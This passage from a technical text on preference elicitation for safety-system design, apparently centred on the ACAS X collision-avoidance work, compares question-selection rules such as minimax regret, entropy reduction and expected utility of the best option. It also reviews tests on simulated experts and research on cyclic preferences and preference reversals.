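No aviation expert would answer 539 questions, but the bound is pessimistic. In a test with 100 simulated customers for a wireless headset with four attributes, about ten questions established the sign of every weight, while the theory guaranteed this only after 39. The method also did better overall than the one from 2004. However, the simulated customers never made mistakes and had very similar tastes. Engineers also usually know the signs of safety weights beforehand.

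### Questions that reduce regret

These methods are designed to estimate the weights accurately everywhere, but the team may only need to know which of a few designs is best. Minimax regret can focus the questions on that choice. A simple rule is to compare the design with the smallest maximum regret to the design that could beat it by the most. Before any answers, the design with the smallest maximum regret is B. Its maximum regret is 0.4, because D would be better by that much at w = 1, so the first pair to show is B and D.

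The team can also check every pair. For each possible answer, it works out which design would then have the smallest maximum regret and how large that regret would be.

| Pair | Tie point | Maximum regret if the expert prefers the first | If the expert prefers the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.571 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| A or C | 0.538 | 0.062 | 0.023 |
| A or D | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 |
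| B or D | 0.600 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| C or D | 0.563 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Asking about B and D guarantees a regret of at most 0.080, while asking about C and D lowers that bound to 0.038, so a cautious team would begin with C and D, the two most extreme designs. The simple rule takes less computation because it doesn't examine every pair, which matters when there are thousands of pairs.

Neither version needs a prior, but both share the weaknesses of minimax regret, which focuses on the worst case and treats every answer as correct.

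### Expected entropy reduction

A team that has a posterior distribution can measure how much it expects to learn from each question. The *entropy* of a distribution measures its uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible values of w and p is the probability of each. With w equally likely to be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, H is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If the team were certain of w, H would be zero.

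The expected reduction for a pair takes five steps. For C and D, with the logistic response model and a slope of 10, they are:

1. Work out the probability that the expert prefers D at each value of w. It is 0.269 at w = 0.5, 0.646 at 0.6 and 0.900 at 0.7.
2. Average these over the current distribution. The expert prefers D with probability 0.605 and C with probability 0.395.
3. Update the distribution for each answer. "D over C" gives the three values of w probabilities of 0.148, 0.356 and 0.496, with an entropy of 1.440 bits. "C over D" gives 0.617, 0.299 and 0.084, with an entropy of 1.251 bits.
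4. Average the two entropies, weighted by the probability of each answer: 0.605 × 1.440 + 0.395 × 1.251 = 1.366 bits.
5. Subtract the result from the current entropy: 1.585 − 1.366 = 0.219 bits.

The team repeats this for every pair and shows the one with the largest reduction. The last column of the table gives the expected value of information, which uses the same probabilities.

| Pair | Probability that the expert prefers the first | Entropy reduction, bits | Expected value of information |
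|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.546 | 0.055 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.653 | 0.149 | 0.0050 |
| A or D | 0.549 | 0.011 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.638 | 0.038 | 0 |
| B or D | 0.500 | 0.107 | 0.0008 |
| C or D | 0.395 | **0.219** | **0.0068** |

Choice balance is not enough when experts make mistakes, as the pair A and D shows. The two answers are almost equally likely, but comparing A and D reduces the entropy less than any other question. Their utilities never differ by more than 0.05 at these weights, so the answer is close to 50/50 whatever w is. The answer for C and D depends much more on w, because C is ahead by 0.10 at one end of the range and D is ahead by 0.22 at the other.

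The team can also compute this reduction from the answers instead of the weights. It equals the current entropy of the answer minus the average entropy the answer would have if the team knew w. For A and D, this is 0.993 − 0.982 = 0.011.

Lepird used entropy reduction for ACAS X. Because he allowed "indifferent" as an answer, he ran the sampling algorithm three times for each candidate pair, once per answer, and estimated the entropy of each sample. With ten earlier answers and a linear utility function, checking 100 pairs took about 10 seconds on a four-core computer in 2015. The time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, so checking all 4,950 pairs from a set of 100 designs would take just over eight minutes, though the work is easy to divide among processors. The team can avoid most of this computing time by using the calculation based on the answers, which needs only one sample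 from the current posterior. For every pair, the team averages the probabilities of the answers over that same sample.

Lepird's response model doesn't account for how far apart two designs are, so a pair of nearly identical designs can look as informative as a pair of clearly different ones. The team should exclude nearly identical pairs or add noise to the utilities in the model.

### Expected value of information

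Entropy treats all uncertainty about the weights alike. The *expected value of information* counts only the uncertainty that affects the choice of design. It is the expected utility of the design the team would choose after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the design it would choose now.

In the example, the team would currently choose A, with an expected utility of −0.44. If the expert prefers D to C, A remains the best choice. If the expert prefers C, the mean of w falls to 0.547 and B's expected utility exceeds A's by 0.017. This answer has a probability of 0.395, so asking the question raises expected utility by 0.017 × 0.395 = 0.0068.

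Both measures favour C and D here, but they differ on other pairs. Asking about B and D reduces entropy about 70% as much as asking about A and C, but is worth only a sixth as much. Three of the questions are worth nothing, because the team would choose A after either answer.

Lepird reports that Chajewska and colleagues used the expected value of information to choose questions in prenatal counselling. They kept a normal distribution for the patient's utility of each outcome and updated it from the patient's answers about gambles. Guo and Sanner later tested several rules that need less computation. One compares the current best design with the design most likely to be better.

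That rule can consider only pairs that include the current best design. In the example, the current best is A, and B, C and D each have a one-third chance of being better than A. The rule therefore can't choose between comparing A with B, with C or with D, although one of these questions reduces the entropy by 0.149 bits and another by 0.011. It can never select the pair C and D. Lepird criticises this restriction because a comparison between two inferior designs may reveal more about the weights. The rule did poorly in his test with an error-free expert.

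### When the designs are not yet known

Lepird rejected the expected value of information as a way to choose questions for ACAS X. He argued that calculating it requires the utility of the best possible design after each answer. The team would have to evaluate every possible design to find that, and if it could do so, it would not need an optimiser. Entropy reduction avoids this problem because it needs only the posterior over the weights and some designs to compare. The team takes those designs from the previous round of optimisation, so all of them are feasible. Lepird conceded that some questions will be about designs nobody wants, but argued that the answers can still help the optimiser make similar trade-offs between better designs.

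Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, show a way around the objection. The team does not have to simulate every design if it can predict the results. They use two Gaussian processes. One predicts the metric values from a design's settings, using the designs already simulated, and the other predicts the expert's utility from the metric values. To choose a question, their method:

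1. draws one random function from the model of the metrics, which gives a plausible set of results for every possible design;
2. finds the pair of results in this set with the highest value of E[max{u(x), u(y)}], where the expectation is over the uncertain utility function;
3. shows this pair to the expert.

Lin and colleagues call the quantity in step 2 the *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO. It is much easier to compute than the expected value of information, and they prove that for an error-free expert the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest expected value of information. This is because the team can always choose the design that the expert preferred, so its expected utility after the answer is at least the pair's EUBO. Conversely, the best possible question leads the team to one of two designs, depending on the answer. An expert who compared those two designs directly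 would always pick the better one, so their EUBO is at least the expected utility that the team achieves with that question.

Lin and colleagues prove a weaker result for an expert who makes mistakes. If each perceived utility has a random error with standard deviation λ, the question with the highest EUBO score is worth at least as much as the best question for an error-free expert, minus 0.43λ. This bound is useful only if the noise is small. In the four-design example, λ is about 0.12, so the subtracted term is 0.051. The best question for an error-free expert is worth only 0.017, so the result guarantees nothing. EUBO ranks "A or B" and "A or C" joint highest, even though "A or B" is worth nothing when the expert is this unreliable.

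Their method makes the calculation tractable, provided that the team can predict the metrics reasonably well. Their simulations covered problems with three to nine metrics and began with 16 or 32 evaluated designs. The simulated experts chose the worse option 10% of the time, and the EUBO rules performed at least as well as the alternatives. When the pairs came from a box of conceivable metric values instead of from plausible designs, they included results that no design could achieve. The researchers also derived a rule that fully accounts for the uncertainty about which results are achievable, but estimated that it would take several minutes per question, too long for someone waiting at a screen.

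The argument for EUBO does not depend on modelling utility as a Gaussian process. A safety team could still model utility as a weighted sum with positive weights, so that fewer collisions always count as better, and use a Gaussian process only for the metrics.

### Planning several questions ahead

Each of these rules is based only on the next question, which can be short-sighted. Among the four designs, asking about C and D gives the best guarantee on regret after one question. But if the expert prefers D, w could be anywhere above 9/16. B, A or D could then be best, and one more question may not settle which. If the team starts with A and B, two questions are always enough to find the best design. The team next asks about A and D if the expert prefers A, or about B and C if the expert prefers B.

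The expected value of information has the same weakness. With an unreliable expert, a single question about A and B is worth nothing, because A remains the best choice even if the expert answers "B over A". But if the expert independently gave that answer twice, the mean of w would fall to 0.555 and the team would switch to B. A team that asks only questions with immediate value would not ask the first time, so it would never get the two answers that justify switching.

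In 2002, Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* proposed planning the whole sequence of questions. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a model for choosing a series of actions when the state of the world is hidden. ACAS X uses the same kind of model to decide when to alert a pilot. In elicitation, the hidden state is the expert's utility function, and the actions are asking any of the available questions or stopping to recommend a design. The best plan balances the effort of asking against the quality of the final decision.

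Solving such a model is hard because both the utility function and the questions can vary continuously, so standard methods do not apply. Lepird reports that Boutilier's approximate solution took more than seven hours to compute for a choice between seven items, and that the resulting system sometimes got stuck in loops or produced nonsensical questions. Like most of the other rules, Boutilier's method assumed a fixed list of items. For a short list, a team could search two questions ahead. With four designs and two possible answers to each question, that means examining 6 first questions and, for each answer to each of them, 6 second questions, or 78 in all.

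### Pairs, gambles and rankings

An answer to a pairwise query gives at most one bit of information, or 1.585 bits if the expert may also say "indifferent". The table shows that errors can reduce this to a small fraction of a bit, so one might want to ask for more information in each query.

Ranking m designs can provide up to log₂(m!) bits, which is 4.6 bits for four designs. The actual amount is smaller if utility is a weighted sum. The six pairs among A, B, C and D have six different tie points, so w can lie in only seven intervals, and only seven of the 24 possible rankings can occur. A ranking therefore provides at most 2.8 bits, about as much as three well-chosen comparisons. With twelve metrics, an expert must read 48 numbers to rank four designs, but only 24 to compare two. Asking only for the best of four, as Toubia and his co-authors did, provides at most two bits, and the expert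 must still read all 48 numbers.

With a gamble, the team can adjust the probabilities to place the tie point where it wants, though each answer is no more informative because the expert still picks one of two options. After "A over B", w lies between 4/7 and 1, with a midpoint of 0.786. No pair among the four designs ties above 2/3. But at w = 0.8, A for certain ties with a gamble that gives D with probability 80% and B with probability 20%. The gamble's average scores are (0.18, 0.88), which means 0.02 less risk and 0.08 more alerts than A.

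This works only if the expert judges gambles by their average scores. Someone who dislikes uncertainty would choose A even if their w were above 0.8, and the team would underestimate the weight on risk. Questions about gambles are also harder to answer, which is why Lepird avoided them.

### Real and imaginary designs

Imaginary designs are another way to place the tie point freely. The June 2026 method depends on them, because each cut fixes only the difference between the two designs. The team can make a question easier to read by adding the same amount to both designs or scaling the difference, since neither change moves the cut. The paper compares two versions of one question, (5, 3, 4) against (4, 4, 4) and (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) against (6.3, 5.8, 6.1). The whole numbers are easier to compare, but the decimals may describe real products better.

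For a safety system with twelve metrics, the team could make ten of them equal in both designs, so that the expert weighs only two differences. Simulated designs rarely match on so many metrics. Making them equal saves a lot of effort, but it relies on utility being a weighted sum of the metrics. If the expert's view of alerts depends on the number of reversals, an answer about designs with an unrealistic number of reversals may not apply to designs that engineers can build. The imaginary design at (0.2, 0.7) has a similar defect, because it beats A on alerts at the same level of risk, which perhaps no real design can do.

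Lepird shows only simulated designs, which keeps the questions relevant but limits how the team can divide the remaining possible utility functions. Lin and colleagues compromise by showing predicted results that some design could plausibly achieve.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to ask a fixed number of questions, which lets the team tell the expert in advance how long the session will take. The headset test allowed 30. A limit on the remaining uncertainty, such as the interval of 0.05 in the classifier study, adapts the number of questions to the answers but may require more precision than the decision needs. After "A over B" and "A over D", w lies in an interval of length 0.095. A team with a limit of 0.05 would ask at least one more question, even though A is already the best of the four designs for every remaining w.

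The team can tie the stopping rule to the decision by stopping when the maximum regret is zero or small enough to accept. A Bayesian team can instead stop when the best question is worth less than the effort of answering it. In the three-value example, knowing w exactly would raise the expected utility by only 0.02, so no series of questions can be worth more than that. To compare a question's value with that effort, someone must express the expert's time in the same units as collisions and alerts, which is another exchange rate that designers find hard to state. Since the team looks only one question ahead, a value of zero for the best question doesn't prove that further questions are useless, as the repeated question about A and B showed.

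While an optimiser is still producing new designs, the team has to recheck a rule based on regret or value of information after each round. Lepird describes a loop in which the optimiser runs for a while, the expert compares some of the results, and the optimiser continues with the new weights. Lin and colleagues tested whether the expert has to return each time. In their simulations, asking EUBO questions over several rounds led to only slightly better designs than asking them in a single session after the first batch of evaluations.

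## Tests on simulated experts with known preferences

Lin and colleagues could compare one long session with several short ones because their experts were computer programs with known utility functions. Nobody knows a human expert's true utility function, so a team can check whether a fitted function predicts the person's next answers, but not how far its weights are from the right ones. People also get tired and remember earlier questions, so the same person can't go through a hundred sessions that each start afresh.

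A test on a simulated expert has four steps:

1. The researchers write down a utility function and keep it from the elicitation method.
2. A program answers each question by comparing the utilities of the two designs, with random errors if the researchers want a fallible expert.
3. The method estimates the utility function from the answers alone.
4. The researchers compare the estimate with the function they wrote, then repeat the test many times and average the errors.

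Researchers also use such tests to pick a method before they involve people. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) compares several algorithms in simulation, including minimax regret and random questions, and uses the results to choose one for a study with human stakeholders. It measures error as the straight-line distance between the true and estimated weight vectors, both scaled to length 1. This is equivalent to the error angle, with a distance of 0.1 corresponding to 5.7 degrees.

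### Lepird's comparison of four methods

Lepird gave his simulated expert the weights (5, −1, 2), so higher values were better on the first and third metrics and worse on the second. He generated 100 designs by drawing each metric at random between 0 and 1. Each method received up to 50 answers about pairs of these designs, and he ran each test 100 times. He measured error as the angle between the estimated and true weights.

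Three of the methods used Lepird's Bayesian inference with a flat prior and differed only in how they chose questions. The fourth was UTASTAR, the linear programming method, which has no rule for choosing questions, so Lepird used random ones. He also restricted UTASTAR's utility function to a weighted sum because piecewise-linear functions extrapolate badly.

| Fitting method | Questions | Place with an error-free expert | Place with a fallible expert |
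|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Largest expected fall in entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Bayesian | Random | 2 | 2 |
| UTASTAR, made linear | Random | 3 | 4 |
| Bayesian | Current best against the design most likely to beat it | 4 | 3 |

Lepird used the *bootstrap* to check whether the order of the methods was due to chance. He drew new samples from the original runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the mean errors 10,000 times, counting how often two methods switched order.

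| Change of places | Error-free expert | Fallible expert |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy questions no better than random ones | 0.0140 | 0.0000 |
| Bayesian with random questions no better than UTASTAR | 0.0046 | not reported |
| Entropy questions no better than UTASTAR | 0.0000 | not reported |
| Entropy questions no better than best-against-likeliest | not reported | 0.0000 |
| Random questions no better than best-against-likeliest | not reported | 0.0000 |

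Only the second row fairly compares two fitting methods, because both used random questions. The Bayesian method's lead in that row is unlikely to be due to chance. But every run used the same three weights, so the bootstrap can't show whether the ranking would hold for other weights or for twelve metrics.

The negative weight may also have put UTASTAR at a disadvantage. A linear program that allows only positive weights can't get closer than 10.5 degrees to (5, −1, 2) unless someone first reverses the second metric. Lepird doesn't say whether he reversed it.

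### An expert who is usually indifferent

For the fallible expert, Lepird used Guo and Sanner's response model for simulated users. The expert answers "indifferent" with probability exp(−0.1 × the difference in utility), and otherwise chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with a slope of 1. The probabilities suggest that these settings don't give a reasonable number of indifferent and inconsistent answers, although Lepird thought they did.

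| Difference in utility | "Indifferent" | Prefers the better design | Prefers the worse design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.951 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.160 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.670 | 0.324 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.449 | 0.551 | 0.0002 |
| Average over random pairs | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.017 |

The largest possible difference is 8, between a design that is best on every metric and one that is worst on every metric. This expert would be indifferent between those two designs 45% of the time. On average, 50 answers to random questions contain about 42 indifferences, seven correct preferences and fewer than one wrong preference.

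The cause is the scale of the utilities. In Guo and Sanner's simulations, each attribute contributed up to about 100 units of utility. When two options differ by 30 units, a coefficient of 0.1 gives only a 5% chance of "indifferent". Lepird's utilities run from −1 to 7, so the same coefficient produces ties in almost all comparisons. A coefficient of 1 would have made the expert indifferent for about 30% of random pairs, and almost never for pairs with the largest difference in utility.

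The large number of ties affects the two fitting methods differently. For each "indifferent" answer, the linear program adds slack if the two designs differ in utility. It can't avoid this by shrinking all the weights, because they must sum to 1. Over random pairs, this slack is smallest on average when the three weights are equal, because the differences on separate metrics then cancel most. Even with the second metric reversed, equal weights are 32.5 degrees from the true ones, and more answers of the same kind would not bring the program much closer.

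Lepird's Bayesian model does not fix the length of the weight vector. A short vector makes "indifferent" fairly probable for every pair, whatever its direction, so the few strict answers can still determine that direction.

Lepird reports that UTASTAR did only marginally better than guessing weights at random, and that its error eventually stopped falling. He attributes this to contradictory answers and the program's tendency to return a corner of the polyhedron. Because runs had fewer than one wrong preference on average, the ties are probably the larger cause. The test therefore measures how each method handles indifference as much as how it handles contradiction. Discarding the indifferent answers might have narrowed the gap between the methods. The comparison between entropy questions and random ones is sounder because both used the same Bayesian model.

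### Gaussian processes with up to nine metrics

Huber and colleagues tested a more flexible model on larger problems. They modeled utility with a Gaussian process and chose questions by EUBO, the expected utility of the better design in a pair. Each of the four problems had a different true utility function, hidden from the method. Each run began with answers about random pairs and continued with 50 chosen questions.

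| Problem | Settings | Metrics | True utility function | Random pairs | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ7 | 5 | 3 | Sum of the metrics | 12 | 62 |
| DTLZ2 | 9 | 6 | Distance from a target | 20 | 70 |
| WFG3 | 14 | 9 | Exponential | 30 | 80 |
| Car cab design | 7 | 9 | Piecewise linear | 16 | 66 |

The tests measured *regret*, here the true utility of the best possible design minus that of the recommended one. In the main tests, the simulated expert made no mistakes.

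The researchers compared four versions of their method. Two versions searched all possible designs while asking questions, and two chose only from a Pareto front that a genetic algorithm had computed beforehand. In each pair, one version modelled utility as a function of the metrics and the other as a function of the design's settings.

The method that searched for designs while asking the expert questions, and modelled utility as a function of the metrics, worked best overall. On the three-metric problem, the versions that used a map of the Pareto front did better because the map was accurate. With six metrics, they improved quickly at first and then levelled off because the map was too coarse to contain a better design. They fell further behind on WFG3, which has nine metrics. Modelling utility as a function of the design settings was slightly better only for the car cab, which has fewer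 settings than metrics.

These results support asking questions during the search, but they don't show that a Gaussian process beats a weighted sum, because no version modelled utility as a weighted sum. On DTLZ7 the true utility was a weighted sum, so a linear method would have had only two numbers to learn. The version closest to an outside competitor used a mapped front and modelled utility as a function of the settings. It resembles a 2021 method by Taylor and colleagues, but Huber and colleagues replaced that method's rule for choosing questions with their own.

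The tests also assume that designs can be evaluated quickly. With more than three metrics, the genetic algorithm ran 1,500 designs for 2,500 generations, or 3.75 million evaluations. Evaluating one ACAS X design takes 20 minutes, so at that rate the evaluations would take more than 140 years.

In further tests, the simulated expert made mistakes in about 15% or 30% of comparisons between designs in the top 1% by utility. Regret still fell, but more slowly. The errors followed the logistic formula, so the expert was more reliable when designs were further apart in utility, and the overall error rate was probably lower than 15% or 30%. Offering the expert a final menu of 4 or 16 designs instead of one reduced regret, especially after few or noisy answers.

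To make the Gaussian process favour improvements in every metric, Huber and colleagues also tried adding 64 imaginary comparisons in which the preferred design was better on all metrics. The gains were modest, but the change takes none of the expert's time.

### Rankings and clusters against pairs

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) asked in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* whether pairwise comparisons are the best kind of question. Their simulated users judged designs on five metrics. Each user had a randomly generated utility function, a weighted sum of rising curves that ran from 0 to 1. The researchers added normally distributed errors to the utilities, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

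Each question introduced one new design, and a Gaussian process learned from the answers. With *pairwise* questions, the user compared the new design with the winner of the previous question. With *ranking*, the user placed the new design in an ordered list of all designs seen so far. With *clustering*, the user named the best design and sorted the others into groups. With *top-rank*, the user ordered only the best few.

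Pairwise questions performed worst at both noise levels. They took longer to produce good designs and ended at a lower utility, most clearly when the answers were noisy. Ranking generally performed best, though at the higher noise level it did not differ significantly from clustering or top-rank.

However, comparing the methods by number of questions favors the ranking method, because placing a new design among 15 others takes about four comparisons, while a pairwise question takes one. The simulated users also judged every earlier design again, with fresh random errors, each time a new one arrived. Zintgraf and colleagues argue that extra comparisons can't be the whole explanation, because the other methods also converged to a higher utility. But their pairwise questions always included the previous winner, much like the rule that did badly in Lepird's tests. A rule that could choose any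 pair might have narrowed the gap.

The advantage disappeared with human participants. The researchers recruited 50 people online to choose between job offers that differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. They described a utility function in words and asked each person to answer according to it, so they could still measure the utility of the result. Participants had one minute for each type of question (pairwise, ranking and clustering), and all three types led to similar utility. They answered about 15 pairwise questions in the minute, but only 8 to 10 of the others. When asked which type they would want in a decision tool, they still put ranking first most often, though slightly more of them found it too much effort.

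The researchers then tried the method with two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam, who chose among 75 traffic-control settings with 11 metrics. The experts needed 22 and 20 pairwise questions before they were satisfied, but only 8 and 12 rankings. Both preferred ranking, which led them to the same setting, whereas pairwise questions led them to different ones. The researchers did not know these experts' utility functions, so they could not tell which settings were closer to the experts' true preferences.

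### Errors in the weights and errors in the choice

A method can find the expert's favourite design without learning much about the rest of the utility function. In *Integrating a human designer's preferences in Multidisciplinary Design Optimization*, Reverdy, Reddy and colleagues (2014) measured success at both tasks in the same runs. Their simulated designer made no mistakes and had a curved additive utility function over three metrics. The designs came from a mathematical test problem whose Pareto front is one eighth of a sphere.

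The method was UTA, with 25 segments for each metric. It began with a ranking of random designs and fitted a utility function to it. In each later round it added the design that the fitted function rated highest, and in one version also a random design nearby. The researchers ran 500 simulations and recorded two measures:

- the distance between the estimated best design and the true one;
- *Kendall's tau*, which compares the true and estimated rankings of all the designs considered so far, and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

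The later rounds brought the estimated best design closer to the true one but left Kendall's tau almost unchanged. Only a larger set of random designs at the start improved the overall ranking. With 50 designs in total, the version that added only the estimated best did better with 30 random designs at the start than with 10 or 50. The version that also added a neighbour did best with 10, probably because the neighbours provided some of the exploration.

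These totals count designs, and the method uses a series of pairwise comparisons to place each new design in the ranking. Ranking 50 designs that arrive in random order takes about 260 questions on average, five times as many as Lepird allowed. The researchers also explain how to apply the method to a turbine blade, but they tested it only on the mathematical problem.

Lepird's error angle likewise measures error across the whole utility function. Guo and Sanner measured how much utility the user lost by accepting the recommended item. They report that asking only about pairs that include the current best item increased this loss very little. In Lepird's error-free test, a rule with the same limit came last, and he attributes the difference in results to how error was measured.

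The two measures can rank methods differently. In the four-design example with a true weight of 0.6, an estimate 6 degrees off towards risk still selects A, the best design, while an estimate only 4 degrees off towards alerts selects B.

The loss is the better measure for a fixed list of designs. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) makes the same distinction between finding the best alternative and building a complete preference model. Lepird's choice of the angle is reasonable for ACAS X because the optimiser will use the weights to evaluate designs that don't exist yet. But the angle also counts errors in trade-offs that no achievable design would involve.

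### Experts who follow the method's own formula

Researchers have to invent the simulated expert whichever error they measure, and they often base it on assumptions close to those of the method they are testing.

| Test | True utility | Fitted utility | Errors in the answers | Errors the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepird | Weighted sum | Weighted sum | None, or Bradley-Terry with ties | Variation in the weights |
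| Guo and Sanner | Additive | Additive | Bradley-Terry with ties | A fixed threshold for ties |
| Huber and colleagues | Four different forms | Gaussian process | None, or logistic | Logistic |
| Zintgraf and colleagues | Additive, curved | Gaussian process | Normal | Normal |
| Reverdy and colleagues | Additive, curved | Additive, piecewise linear | None | Slack |

Guo and Sanner generated their simulated answers with a different formula from the one in their model, to test whether the method would still work. Lepird's fallible expert also departs from his response model but still follows his weighted sum. By contrast, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) generates its simulated pairwise answers from the same form of utility function that its method uses, plus random noise, so the method only has to find the right parameters.

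None of the five tests in the table simulates an expert whose errors have a common cause, such as misreading the scale for alerts. The simulated random errors tend to average out over many answers, but misreading the scale would shift every answer in the same direction.

These tests can also miss a wrong form for the utility function. If a team tests a weighted-sum method on simulated experts who use weighted sums and answer without mistakes, the error will approach zero as the answers accumulate. But the real expert might square each score before adding, like the one who preferred design Q in the dent of the front. The method would then recommend P or R however many questions it asked, at a loss of 0.11 on that expert's scale. The team could discover the problem by adding a few simulated experts with curved or interacting preferences to the test.

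## Noisy, contradictory and systematically biased answers

A simulated expert makes only the kinds of mistake its programmers choose. When a real expert's answers don't fit any utility function of the assumed form, the team has to work out why. The expert may have made a slip, such as clicking on the wrong design, the team may have assumed the wrong form of utility function, or the way the team asked the question may have biased the answers.

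### How each cause looks in the data

Suppose three experts each answer all six questions about designs A, B, C and D:

- The *careless* expert has a weighted sum with w = 0.62, but clicks on the wrong design when comparing B with C.
- The *curved* expert never slips and has the utility −(risk + √alerts). For this expert, the first few needless alerts do the most harm.
- The *swayed* expert never slips and has a w of 0.62 when both metrics are easy to grasp. But the screen shows risk as a tiny rate, which makes it look negligible, and the expert answers as if w were 0.45.

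| Question | Careless | Curved | Swayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | B |
| A or C | A | A | C |
| A or D | A | A | A |
| B or C | C | C | C |
| B or D | D | D | B |
| C or D | D | D | C |
| Weights that fit all six answers | None | None | Any w below 1/2 |
| B or C, asked again | B, most likely | C | C |
| B or C, with risk shown more clearly | B, most likely | C | B |

The careless and curved experts give identical answers. No weighted sum fits these answers, because "D over B" requires a w above 0.6 and "C over B" requires one below 0.5. But the answers contain no cycle and form the ranking A, D, C, B, and every ranking fits some utility function.

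Both experts like A best, so the cause of the misfit makes no difference until the optimiser finds a new design. Suppose it finds a very quiet one at (0.85, 0.01). The curved expert prefers it to A, scoring it −0.95 against −1.09 for A. The careless expert prefers A, scoring the new design −0.53 against −0.43 for A. A team that dismisses "C over B" as a slip would steer the optimiser away from the designs the curved expert wants.

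Consistent answers are weak evidence that the weights are right. The swayed expert's answers fit a weighted sum perfectly, so the team has no reason to suspect a problem. It would choose C, which lowers this expert's utility by 0.106 when w is 0.62.

No utility function fits a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A cycle can come from a single slip, but an expert can also produce one by deliberately following a rule. Suppose the expert picks the safer design when two designs differ by less than 0.5 on alerts, and the quieter one when they differ by more. A is the safest and noisiest design, and C is the least safe and quietest. A and B differ by 0.4 on alerts, B and C by 0.3, and A and C by 0.7. The expert will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time.

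### How often people choose in cycles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce preference cycles in the laboratory. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the payoffs as numbers but the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. He expected people to compare neighbouring gambles by payoff and distant ones by probability.

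Eight of 18 Harvard students showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. Those eight then compared every pair 20 times over five weeks, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of them chose in cycles, counting the gamble chosen more often in each pair as the preferred one. One student chose the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of the comparisons between neighbours, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time.

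In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected the students who showed the pattern, 15 of them, and adjusted the spacing of the scores for each person. About 31% of the triples of applicants gave a cycle, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive preferences and random variation. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but found the rule behind the cycles reasonable when Tversky explained it.

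Suppose a person compares two options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. Tversky also proved that, with three or more attributes, these choices are always transitive only if every conversion is linear. An expert who compares twelve pairs of numbers side by side and gives less than proportional weight to small differences will therefore make cyclic choices among some options, even while using all the information.

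Researchers disagree about how common such cycles are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that researchers had confused changing preferences with intransitive ones. Suppose an expert ranks three designs, from best to worst, as A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Each ranking is transitive, but the expert prefers A to B on two of the three days, B to C on two and C to A on two, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

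Changing but transitive rankings can explain only some patterns of answers. Tversky's student chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.25 one 45% of the time, and the $4.25 gamble over the $4.00 one 85% of the time. Both preferences must have held at once at least 30% of the time, so a student with transitive rankings would choose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one at least that often. This student did so 15% of the time, but the shortfall is only three answers out of 20. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all such limits together for this student, chance could easily explain the deviations (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight students showed a statistically significant departure from changing but transitive rankings.

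They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets showed a significant violation, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. Both came from the same person.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choices to separate preferences from noise. In two existing data sets, they found that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity reflected intransitive preferences, which no model of transitive preferences and noisy choices could explain.

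Both sides could be right, because Tversky said he was testing whether reliable cycles can occur, not how often they do, and he chose gambles and participants that were likely to produce them. A safety team that sees a cycle once should first suspect a mistake in one of the answers. A cycle that recurs when the questions are repeated deserves more attention, and for A, B and C it even rules out a weighted sum whose weight w drifts between answers. No w fits both "A over B" and "C over A", so under that model the designer can't give each of those answers more than half the time.

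### Choosing and pricing

Changing the type of question can reverse a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired a safe bet with a long shot of similar expected value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately.

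In the first experiment, 173 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, reversing their preference. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so the reversed choices had not been close calls.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Type of price | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
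|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real payoffs | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain these figures. They assumed that each person had the same true preference in both tasks and made errors at a fixed rate in each. No error rates could reproduce the results, and even the closest fit was poor because it would make the two kinds of reversal equally common.

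The proposed explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and then reducing it too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. In the second experiment, the size of the prize affected prices but not choices, while the size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices.

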